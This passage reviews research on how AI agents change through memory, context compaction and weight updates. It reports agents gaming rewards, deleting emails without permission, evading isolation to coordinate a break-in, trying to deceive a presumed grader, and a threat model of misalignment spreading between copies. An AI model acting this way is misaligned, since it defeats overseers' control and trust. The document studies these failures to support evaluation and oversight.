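Agents can also create their own unfamiliar conditions. In another game from Shah and colleagues, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can use shields to destroy the monsters. The researchers trained one agent on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and then tested it on games of 200 steps. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields it no longer needed, and it gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on long games. Training on games of 100 steps solved the problem because it gave the agent practice without monsters.

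That agent had stopped learning before the test. In a further experiment, the agent never stops learning and the researchers never reset its world. It lives on a 10×10 grid with up to ten trees and gets one point for each tree it cuts down. New trees appear more often when more are standing. With *n* trees, the chance of a new one at each step is

$$r = \max\left\{r_{\min},\ 0.3\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right\}.$$

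| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step |
|---|---|
| 9 | 29% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 0 | 0.0001% |

The best long-term policy is to leave most trees standing. But at first the agent moved at random and rarely cut one down, so getting better at cutting always increased its reward. Its experience up to then didn't show whether the goal was to cut trees sustainably or as fast as possible. Once it was skilled enough, it cut down every tree in most copies of its world, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time.

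Eventually the agent learned to leave the trees alone when only a few were standing, and the forest recovered. By the end it cut trees mainly when there were at least seven. When the researchers set $r_{\min}$ to zero, so that a bare forest could never regrow, the agent still cut down every tree.

Learning caused the harm in this case, since the untrained agent rarely cut down trees and a frozen copy of it would have kept its forest. But freezing the agent when its reward peaked would not have saved the forest, because by then it was already cutting trees faster than they could regrow.

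The recovery also depended on the agent learning from 256 copies of its world at once. If all of them were bare, a new tree would appear in one of them about every 4,000 steps, giving the agent another chance to learn. With only one world, it would wait about a million steps on average for a new tree.

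## Long-run experiments: the effect of many rounds of adaptation

A short test would not have shown that the tree-cutting agent would later destroy its forest. Language-model agents can also change over weeks of use as they save notes, summarize their own histories or retrain on their own work. Several research groups have put agents through many rounds of adaptation and compared them with versions that didn't adapt. Most of the histories in these experiments are simulated or written by hand, so the experiments are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

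### A coding agent that learns from its successes

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent save lessons from its own work. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, and learned over three rounds on 50 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The share it solved rose from 46% to 60%.

The researchers then gave the model 160 requests for malicious code, with and without the saved lessons in its context. They also tried adding a warning that the lessons were for reference only and that the model had to decide for itself.

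| | No memory | Memory | Memory and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

The agent became much more willing to write harmful code, even though its lessons came from ordinary programming. Shao and colleagues suggest that it relied uncritically on past experience.

However, the two tests also differed in their prompts. Both described the model as a helpful coding assistant, but the prompt with memory also told it to learn from its earlier successes and use them to complete the current task. That instruction alone might have made refusals rarer. A test with the same instruction and an empty memory would show how much of the change came from the lessons. The warning did not reduce the share of programming problems solved, but it undid less than half of the damage.

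In a smaller test, the researchers broke the tools that an agent needed and checked whether it invented a result. GPT-4.1 did so in 70% of cases with memory and 60% without it. This is weak evidence, because the difference is only three cases out of 30.

Agents can also change how they organize their work. One system searched for the sequence of steps that scored best on coding tasks, and settled on writing three answers and choosing one. Its accuracy rose from 82% to 93%, but the share of malicious requests it refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The step that chose an answer tended to favour the most detailed one, which for a malicious request could also be the most harmful.

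### When past ratings favour the wrong action

Another of Shao and colleagues' experiments resembles the refund agent case. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each prompt included three successful and three unsuccessful past interactions, along with each action's success rate. In customer service, success meant a satisfaction score of at least 90. In one case, a customer asked about the exchange policy, and the agent issued a refund because refunds had earned high scores before. In another, a medical agent told a user with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths.

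The paper reports that, on average, leading models put past success ahead of the interests of users or the business in more than 60% of cases, though the models differed widely. The table gives the results of one of three runs.

| Model | Unsafe responses in 40 cases |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23 |
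| GPT-5 | 14 |

No model gave an unsafe response without the memory, so the past interactions and success figures caused the failures. But the researchers had designed them to favour the wrong action, so the results don't show how often an agent would build up such a misleading record on its own.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 made no errors in finance, where one user asked for advice on investing money stolen from a grandmother. Shao and colleagues suggest that obviously dangerous or illegal requests trigger a model's safety training, while everyday ones don't. In customer service, every model failed in at least eight of the ten cases. Telling the models to treat memories only as references lowered the average failure rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

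### Sudden and gradual decline

To see how such a habit develops, Shao and colleagues ran a simulated service agent for 100 rounds, with one language model playing both the agent and its customers. Every ten rounds they gave the agent ten test questions. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe, so a test at round 50 would have given no warning. They found in the logs that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and that it then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

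Training a model's weights on its own work produced a more gradual decline in safety. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems, solves them and learns from the results. The researchers tested two such models every ten steps over 200 steps. They also tested finished models that other researchers had trained this way. One with seven billion parameters improved from 19.9% to 31.7% on a coding benchmark. Its share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 70.5% to 63.5%, and its rate of refusing to write malicious code fell from 31.3% to 0.6%.

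The self-made training problems contained nothing harmful. When the researchers instead trained the original model to imitate the correct solutions, its share of safe responses fell even further, to 52.3%. Training on harmless tasks can apparently weaken earlier safety training. Brief extra safety training on another of these models raised its share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.8%, still below the 64.0% it had before it trained itself.

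A developer who tests regularly could notice a gradual decline and stop it, but might catch a sudden one only after it had done harm. The two experiments are only loosely comparable, though, because they used different models and measured different behaviour. The sudden change also comes from a single simulation with ten test questions.

### Checking whether memory is to blame

An agent may do worse from one round to the next because the tasks get harder. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check this. The benchmark has 108 requests for advice and 83 tasks that involve tools such as email. Each comes with a set of memories, some correct and some misleading, such as a note that says a headache medicine works well but leaves out who shouldn't take it. The agent responds to three rounds of related but different requests, and its responses are added to the memory after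 each round. In one version, a simulated user also praises risky shortcuts and criticizes caution.

The table shows how often the agents behaved unsafely, averaged over nine models.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, no feedback | 76% | 78% | 75% |
| Advice, biased feedback | 76% | 84% | 86% |
| Tool tasks, no feedback | 76% | 82% | 84% |
| Tool tasks, biased feedback | 75% | 86% | 90% |

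Agents with memory became steadily less safe over the tool tasks even without feedback, but the memory made almost no difference. The researchers also ran two of the models without memory, and these got worse too, so the later tasks must have been harder. Qwen3-32B went from 78% to 89% without memory and from 77% to 89% with it.

Memory had a large effect on advice. In the first round, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe advice in 27% of cases without memory and 67% with it. The effect of biased feedback is also fairly clear, since the versions with and without it used the same requests.

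Xie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xiong and colleagues, which found that agents tend to follow retrieved experience, so errors in memory can reinforce themselves. The advice results without feedback don't show such a loop, perhaps because three rounds are too few. The errors became more common only after someone or something rewarded them.

The best defence was a tool that let agents correct their memories, together with web search for the advice questions. It reduced GPT-5's unsafe advice in the first round from 49% to 16%, but the rate was back up to 46% after two rounds of biased feedback. An agent that can edit its memory still has to recognize which entries are wrong, and most models became worse at this over the rounds.

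### When stored facts go out of date

The refund agent's memory could cause trouble even if every entry was correct when the agent saved it. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the facts change. In their simulation, an agent must choose the right tool for each of 160 tasks, and its memory records which tool worked for which kind of task. At one point the right tools change without notice. The table gives the success rate after that change, averaged over 50 runs.

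| Memory rule | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Keep every record | 0.21 |
| Replace a record when another tool succeeds | 0.21 |
| No memory | 0.31 |
| Clear the memory after failures | 0.80 |
| TEPA, the paper's own rule | 0.95 |

The agent that kept every record had done well before the change. Afterwards it kept choosing tools that no longer worked and did worse than an agent with no memory. Allowing old records to be replaced didn't help, because the agent could replace a record only after succeeding with another tool, and the old record kept it from trying other tools.

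Zhou and colleagues give a simple condition for when memory does more harm than good. Let ξ be the chance that the agent retrieves an outdated record, η the chance that it then follows it, and *b* the benefit from records that are still correct. Keeping everything is worse than having no memory if

$$\xi\eta > b.$$

If the agent retrieves an outdated record in 80% of cases and follows it half the time, its success rate falls by 40 percentage points. Correct records would have to raise it by at least that much to compensate.

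TEPA counts how often each record has led to success, *s*, and to failure, *f*, and estimates the chance that the record is still valid as

$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

TEPA stops using a record if *q* falls below 0.3 after at least five results. This test alone would be slow, because a record with 20 successes would need 49 failures before *q* fell below 0.3. TEPA therefore also drops a record if its recent success rate is below 0.34. If "recent" meant the last three results, two failures would be enough. Dropped records go into an archive, where people can inspect them and the agent can use them again if the old conditions return.

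The agents in this simulation were simple programs, and every record had an exact label for its kind of task. In a separate test, a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answered questions about facts that had changed. It scored 89% with TEPA, compared with 58% when keeping everything. Replacing each old fact with the new one also scored 89%, because in this test the model was given the new fact directly and didn't have to discover it. On questions that required combining several facts, TEPA scored only 4%.

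Good memory management may also do no more than prevent harm. In a simulation of changing user preferences, a version of TEPA that tested new records before relying on them was right 91% of the time overall, about the same as an agent without memory. After a preference reversed, an agent that kept every record was right only 14% of the time, compared with 84% for the agent without memory.

*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) also recommends overwriting facts that are likely to change, because agents that retrieved old and new values together sometimes averaged them or picked the old one. But overwriting can make earlier values hard to recover. In *PACMI* (2026), a model that rewrote its memories in place answered only 42% of questions about earlier values correctly, while methods that kept the old records answered nearly all of them correctly. The refund agent might need the old 30-day rule to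 settle a dispute about a purchase made before the change, so archiving the old rule is safer than deleting it.

### Rules that disappear from summaries

A long task can involve more text than a model can read at once. The software that runs the agent then usually has a model summarize the history and replaces it with the summary, a process called context compaction. If the summary leaves something out, the agent's behaviour can change without any new experience.

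Two studies from 2026 found that rule violations rose from zero to 30% after compaction. In the earlier one, *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), each test conversation set a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, continued with other work, and ended with a request that would break the rule. None of the seven models broke a rule with the full conversation in context. After one compaction, they broke the rule in 30% of cases, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Over four rounds of compaction, violations rose to 78%.

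The models seem to have broken the rule because the summary left it out. In five of the models, the violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it didn't. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of cases when a summary omitted it, and in none after Chen edited the summary to put the rule back.

The violation rate depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. On company-specific rules, GLM-5.1 had a violation rate of 7% with its own summaries but 53% with DeepSeek's. Developers who test only the model that acts could therefore miss risk that comes from the model that writes the summaries.

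Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety rules, such as not disabling security controls. Models often follow general safety rules without a reminder because of their training, but that training doesn't teach them a particular company's rules, such as a 14-day return limit.

The second study, *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), tested an agent that was asked to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. The compaction summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these, compared with two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept it.

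Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so the missing instruction wasn't the only problem. In one session, the summary had also described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had asked only for suggestions.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates the effect of a shorter context from the effect of missing rules. Its agents never overstepped their limits when they had the full context or a summary that kept those limits. When the summary omitted the limits, the agents overstepped them in 87% of cases.

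All these tests were designed so that a lost rule would matter. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, looked at long software and research tasks instead. Compacting earlier and more often did not measurably change scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But in one benchmark with three rules against cheating, the first summary dropped about one rule on average, and by the tenth compaction about two were missing. A developer who looked only at scores would not notice this loss. The agents could recover their progress by rereading their files, but the rules had appeared only in the conversation.

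Salle and colleagues also studied coding sessions with real users. Summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. This is the best evidence that the problem exists outside the laboratory, although an agent that has lost a rule won't necessarily break it.

The simplest remedy is to keep the rules separate and add them back after each compaction. In Chen's main tests, this used about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero, while agents still completed 99% of permitted requests. A similar method by Wang and colleagues preserved over 90% of instructions, compared with an average of 17% without it. But both methods need a rule that someone has put into words. They would not work if the refund agent had inferred the 14-day limit from its supervisors' reversals, because there would be no written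 rule to add back.

*When Does Memory Help?* found that rewriting a summary after every task handled changing facts well, because the new value replaced the old one. But each rewrite also puts standing rules at risk. An agent may therefore need one method for storing facts that change and another for rules that should stay.

### Continuing someone else's mistake

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike and colleagues had agents manage a simulated stock portfolio while messages pressed them towards a conflicting goal. All the models they tested drifted to some extent, seemingly in part because agents increasingly repeated patterns in their context as it grew longer.

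Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They measured drift from the amounts invested in stocks that served the goal and stocks that worked against it:

$$\text{drift} = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{\text{amount for the goal} - \text{amount against it}}{\text{total budget}}.$$

An agent with $80 of its $100 in the right stocks and $20 in the wrong ones would score 0.2. The newer models' scores stayed very close to zero for 30 steps, despite the pressure.

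Several models continued in the wrong direction when they took over from an older model, GPT-4o-mini, that had already drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. A model can therefore pass a test that starts with an empty history and still fail when it inherits a bad one, as could happen when a company upgrades the model behind an agent but keeps the agent's log.

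Another test resembles the shop's change of policy. Each model spent 15 steps pursuing profit, and then the researchers changed its standing instructions so that its goal was to minimize emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched. So updating the refund agent's instructions might not be enough if its log still contains hundreds of approvals under the old rule.

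Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently only when the prompt explicitly required it to use the whole budget, including money already invested. The results also depended heavily on the setting. Inherited histories had different effects in a simulated emergency room, where agents decided the order of treatment.

### Repeated changes to the weights

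A system that updates its weights doesn't have to fit everything it learns into a limited context, but it can gradually damage itself. Image classifiers provide a clear example. A classifier that learned from clear photographs may have to work in fog, where nobody supplies the correct labels. A method called Tent adjusts some of the classifier's weights to make its predictions on the new images more confident. It does this by reducing their entropy,

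$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the classifier gives to label *k*. With two labels, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.69, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33.

Lowering the entropy of a classifier's predictions helps if it was already leaning towards the right answers. But a classifier that gives every image the same label with complete confidence has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible, and is useless. *RDumb* (Press et al., 2023) tested methods of this kind over long periods of changing conditions. Almost all eventually did worse than the original, unadapted classifier. Resetting the weights to their original values at regular intervals prevented this collapse and worked at least as well as more complicated methods. A reset also discards whatever the system has learned correctly, so it suits systems that can relearn quickly.

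Learning new information can also make a model forget what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) trained a language model on four sets of 500 facts, one after another. The model recalled 50.9% of the first set immediately after training on it, but only 15.7% after training on the other three.

Keeping the weights fixed doesn't completely prevent interference. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) proves that later tasks can make a model worse at earlier ones, even though the earlier examples are still in the context. Longer contexts reduce random errors but don't remove this effect, which is strongest when the tasks are similar. By this account, a new return policy for shoes would interfere more with the policy for kettles than an unrelated translation task would.

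The two kinds of learning also generalize differently. In a 2025 study, Lampinen and colleagues gave language models the same information either in their context or through fine-tuning. The models usually drew more flexible conclusions from context, for example when a question reversed a relation they had learned. Fine-tuning worked better when the training data also included conclusions that a model had drawn from the context.

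Context might also protect a model from forgetting while its weights change. Chan's 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, describes tests of this idea. A model that can tell from its context which task it is doing could make more targeted updates to its weights. For example, a refund agent that recognized a temporary holiday policy as a separate case might learn it without forgetting the rule for the rest of the year.

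## Systems in use: observations, tests and rules

Researchers decided what an agent would experience in most of the long-run experiments, whereas in products the users and the agents themselves fill the memory, and nobody sees more than a small part of it. Developers' documents from 2026 explain fairly clearly how these products adapt, but give much less evidence of how this affects safety.

### How products adapt today

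ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of facts that users asked it to keep. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that also draws on past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the 2026 version, which builds and revises a picture of the user from many conversations without being asked.

OpenAI redesigned ChatGPT's memory partly because memories go out of date. In its example, the old system recommends late-night food in Singapore to a user who has already flown home. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's test results. Between 2025 and 2026, accuracy on questions that depend on the passage of time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%, recall of facts from 67.9% to 82.8%, and adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%. These tests measure whether memory makes answers more useful, so they wouldn't detect a change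 in which requests the model refuses. Shao and colleagues found that a coding agent's saved lessons caused harm through this kind of change.

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of memory in its coding agent, Claude Code. People write instruction files called CLAUDE.md. A team can share one, so a single edit can change how every colleague's agent behaves. Claude also writes its own notes, based on corrections and preferences. Note-taking is on by default, and each session starts by loading up to 200 lines of the notes.

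Anthropic describes both kinds as context, "not enforced configuration", and warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions. To block an action regardless of what Claude decides, a user needs a separate control, such as a permission setting. Reloading instructions after compaction is similar to the remedy that worked in Chen's tests. The software does this for the project's main instruction file, but an instruction given only in conversation can still disappear.

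Few products update their models' weights from live use, but the coding tool Cursor does. It retrains Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit, on the suggestions that users accept and reject, and calls the approach unusual. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a similar method for Cursor's coding agent. The company turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, tests the new version and releases it if the tests show no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on real users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

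Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties. Training at first discarded any example with an invalid command, so the model began to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The company noticed that edits were becoming rarer and changed the reward to stabilize their rate. This is unusually good evidence that learning from use caused a change in behaviour, since the engineers could find the faulty incentive and alter it.

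Composer is a borderline case of adaptation in use. Its versions follow one another quickly, but each has fixed weights and passes a test before release.

### Can long contexts replace weight updates?

Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues against the view that a model might never need to change its weights if it could keep months of work in its context. On that view, new employees may need six months to become useful, and a model could perhaps hold those six months in context. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, from January 2026, reports that several models could already read one to two million tokens (two million is about 25 novels). It quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

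Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, gives several reasons for doubt. A record that grows with every user and every month becomes too expensive to keep. People compress what they learn, which helps them apply it elsewhere. Other copies of a model also can't use what one copy learns in a company's sessions unless it gets back into the weights. Steven Byrnes, whom *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes, considers the harder task of inventing new fields and then building further fields on them. Byrnes doubts that language models can do this at all, and expects they would at least need weight updates, because they struggle with complicated material unlike anything in their training.

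The experiments on learning within a session don't settle the matter. *EdgeBench* measured gains over hours, not months. In *CL-bench*, the best model still failed most tasks based on unfamiliar material, which is closer to Byrnes's concern. As a middle course, the products store summaries and notes outside the weights, where people can still read and delete them.

### What the documented cases show

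The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot for young Americans that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after it had posted racist and abusive messages. Many of its worst posts came from users who told it to repeat their words. Copying a sentence on request requires no lasting change in the system, though people often cite Tay as one that learned hatred from its users.

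Some of Tay's offensive posts were replies to ordinary questions, so copying doesn't explain all of them. Those replies may have come from what users had taught it or from the public data Microsoft used to build it. Peter Lee of Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, which he didn't describe. Microsoft never published what Tay had stored or whether its weights had changed, so outsiders can't tell how much it learned. Lee also said that Microsoft already had a popular chatbot in China and wanted to try the idea in a very different culture. A frozen chatbot could also have failed in that new environment.

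Personas that spread between chats are a more recent example. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* summarizes Adele Lopez's collected cases of "spiral personas", characters that some chatbots adopted in long conversations. The chatbots encouraged users to revive the character in other chats, share prompts that would bring it back and post descriptions of it online. These prompts change the model's behaviour through its context, so adaptation is clearly part of the mechanism. It is less clear what started the spread, because the model must already have been able to play the character, and users who enjoyed it chose to copy the prompts. Cases collected because they are striking also can't show how common the behaviour is.

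In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler" on X. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* treats this as an example of a trait that spread during use, since Grok could read posts about its own earlier behaviour. xAI blamed a change to the bot's instructions that made it echo the tone of users' posts, including extremist ones. Both explanations can be right, because the new instructions may have made Grok easier to influence, after which its own posts and the replies to them gave it more extremist content to echo.

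### The message board

The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, agents that the company had tried to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. Many of them then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that the company didn't intend to release.

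Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the messages and about 1,300 transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

The messages changed what agents did. Agents used methods that others had posted, and one adopted another's system for organizing replies minutes after it appeared. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% before one agent showed that a first break-in worked to over 90% afterwards. These changes happened through context, since the weights did not change during the test.

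But the messages don't explain why the agents looked for one another. On July 6, the day before the main test began, OpenAI replaced the server that held an earlier message board, which erased the board's contents. By July 8, agents had started new boards, and the agent that founded the main one didn't know about the others. Since the habit survived the loss of the stored messages, it must have come from the models' training, the situation they were in, or both.

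There is evidence that both training and the test situation contributed to the agents' behavior. Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI traced the origins of the breach to May 7, during internal tests of an unreleased model, and OpenAI describes a message board that emerged during reinforcement learning in May and June. One researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. An estimated 30% to 40% of the test's target programs were also impossible to exploit in the required way, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

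A rerun without a message board could have separated these causes, but the investigators had no access to the main model. They also relied heavily on AI, including one of the models involved in the attack, to read the transcripts, and they warn that the AI made errors. They did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

The board also helped a mistaken belief spread. Agents had read a paper about the test and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts for cheating, so they tried hard to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such grader. The agents did correct some other mistakes. After several agents reported counterexamples, for example, they dropped a theory about why their machines kept restarting. Shared reports could correct that theory because agents could observe the restarts, but they were unlikely to correct the belief about the grader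 because an agent normally stopped running before it could learn how its work was graded.

### How values could change after release

The agents in this incident were mostly trying to pass their tests. Experience could change a system's goals, which would be more serious. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways this could happen.

Developers choose training material carefully, but nobody selects the experiences a system has after deployment. The post compares such a system to employees who become less honest about their time when their employer rewards billable hours. Composer's habit of asking needless questions is a mild case of the same problem.

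Second, a system might reason its way to new values. An agent that finds helpfulness and honesty in conflict might decide that one always comes first. Without memory, it would lose that conclusion when the session ended, but an agent that saves the conclusion could apply it for months. According to the post, researchers disagree about whether agents will reflect on their goals in this way, and the post supports the possibility with an argument, not observations.

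Third, values could spread between copies of a system through shared memory or shared weight updates. A goal of gaining long-term influence would spread more easily than a goal of only finishing today's task, because it gives a copy a reason to pass it on.

The post also describes three possible benefits. Readable memories would give overseers something to check besides the system's actions. Developers could retrain a system soon after it failed in a new situation, as Cursor did with Composer. An honest agent with a record of its past actions could also explain them better. All three depend on the kind of memory or learning. According to the post, the risks are much greater when updates are hard to read and can take a system arbitrarily far from the version developers tested. It also argues that a method that teaches new skills may not teach better values.

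### Misalignment that spreads during use

Redwood Research argues that spread of this kind is the most plausible near-term way for an AI to become consistently opposed to its developers. A system might behave well most of the time but occasionally adopt a harmful goal, perhaps only when it has a very ambitious task and substantial resources. Tests before release could easily miss something so rare. An affected copy could then pass the goal to other copies through shared code, memory files or the internet, or, if it were skilled enough, by tampering with the servers that run them. The system wouldn't need to deceive its testers, because it might not have had the goal when they examined it.

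Rarity offers little protection. Suppose, for illustration, that the goal arises by itself in one session in 100,000. A test of 10,000 sessions would have a 90% chance of missing it, but a million sessions after release would produce about ten cases. What happens next depends on how many other sessions each case affects.

| Further sessions affected by each case | Expected total from ten original cases |
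|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 100 |
| 1 or more | Keeps growing until something stops it |

Testing sessions separately can estimate how often the goal arises, but not how readily it spreads between copies. To measure that, developers would have to let copies share files and memories during the test.

Redwood Research considers the danger quite unlikely for the models it discusses, because they were too unreliable and too poor at long-term planning and stealth, but it criticises companies for rarely analysing it. It found no discussion of the risk in the reports on Google's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Meta's Muse Spark, all of which now have successors.

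The exception was Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview. According to Redwood Research, the report discusses misalignment spreading between copies and judges the risk low, mainly because the necessary planning seemed "beyond the level of carefulness and strategic competence usually displayed by Mythos Preview". Redwood Research largely agrees, but objects that the report's overall assessment omits this spread and in effect assumes that the model's motives at release will last. It wants Anthropic to add spread as a separate risk and assess how stable those motives are.

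Redwood Research thinks that as capabilities rise, a company can take less reassurance from the absence of such spread in earlier models, even if its next model is only slightly more capable. Redwood's reason is that better planning and hacking would make spread possible. It also doubts that failed early attempts would give reliable warning, because a system without a good opportunity might not try.

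The message board supports part of this argument. Aims and methods spread among hundreds of agents within days through a channel OpenAI had not approved. However, Wijk and colleagues found little sign that the agents were trying to hide from people, and the agents' main aim was to get good scores. The incident is therefore strong evidence that unwanted behaviour can spread between agents, but not that lasting hostile goals do.

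### Evaluating a path

A release test measures a system only before it adapts, but the result is used to judge thousands of copies that diverge as they meet different users. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that developers also set up their monitors using the release version, so a monitor may raise false alarms about an adapted system or miss its new kinds of failure.

They propose letting a system gather experience in a sandbox, a closed test environment, over many sessions. Evaluators could write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to the system, or let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals they would suspend its learning and test its abilities and tendencies. The results would show how the system develops under different experiences.

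Evaluators could then use these paths to train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed system will behave after further experience. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an early example, a formula by Bigelow and colleagues for the point at which a persona takes over. A useful forecast would also include its uncertainty.

Two features of adapting systems could make this plan fail. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. If the difference between two copies doubled every ten sessions, a difference of 0.1% would reach 10% after about 66 sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 33 sessions.

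A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour and settle into whichever one its early experience favours. If 1% of histories lead to a harmful pattern, 100 sandbox runs have a 37% chance of missing it, and 300 runs still have a 5% chance. Even these figures assume that the sandbox produces histories like those in real use. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that it probably can't, because months of real work contain long chains of cause and effect that are hard to fake.

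Nobody yet knows how serious these obstacles are for current systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that developers choose learning methods that avoid them, such as update rules that bring different copies closer together over time. But such a rule works by making early experience matter less, including experience worth keeping. They also suggest limiting how much experience a system can accumulate, and pausing or reversing its learning when forecasts become unreliable.

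Oxford AIGI proposes similar limits. A system that moved too far from its tested state would need a new evaluation, and developers would log what it had learned. Oxford AIGI also suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact after each update, but acknowledges that the tools for this don't exist yet.

### A test with memory on, off and reset

A developer can start with something simpler. Take the refund agent just after the change to 14 days, with its instructions still out of date. The developer runs three versions of it through the same simulated customers and supervisors' reversals:

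- Memory off: the agent has the usual instructions about memory, but its store stays empty.
- Memory on: it saves and rereads notes throughout.
- Reset: it works like the second version, but the developer empties its store after session 40.

At each checkpoint, the developer copies the agent, asks the copy the same questions and then discards it, so that the agent can't learn from the test. The questions cover late returns, which the agent should refuse, and returns of faulty goods, which it should accept at any time. The results in the table are invented.

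| Error | Version | Start | Session 40 | Just after the reset | Session 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves a late return | Memory off | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Approves a late return | Memory on | 95% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Approves a late return | Reset | 95% | 20% | 95% | 20% |
| Refuses faulty goods | Memory off | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Refuses faulty goods | Memory on | 2% | 8% | 8% | 11% |
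| Refuses faulty goods | Reset | 2% | 8% | 2% | 8% |

At the start, all three versions give the same results, so a release test couldn't reveal any difference between them. By session 80, memory has made the agent much better at refusing late returns, but the agent also refuses more customers with faulty goods.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the mix of customer requests. If 100 requests include 10 late returns and 30 faulty items, the agent makes about ten of these errors without memory and four with it. If they include two late returns and 60 faulty items, it makes about three without memory and seven with it. The developer would also have to consider how bad each error is, since refusing someone with a broken kettle may be worse than accepting a late return.

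After the reset, both error rates return to their starting values, so the cause of the change was in the store. If they had stayed where they were, the developer would have to look for a second store, a weight update or a new version of the model. By session 80 the reset agent has made the same mistake again, so emptying the store more often would only delay the problem. OpenAI accidentally ran a test of this kind when it replaced its server.

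The developer should repeat the plan for each version with, say, 20 different sets of customers, because even a thousand questions to one agent would measure only that agent's state, not the state of agents with other histories. If the error rate has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points between histories, the average of 20 has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The developer should also check the worst of the 20, because each customer deals with a single agent rather than the average.

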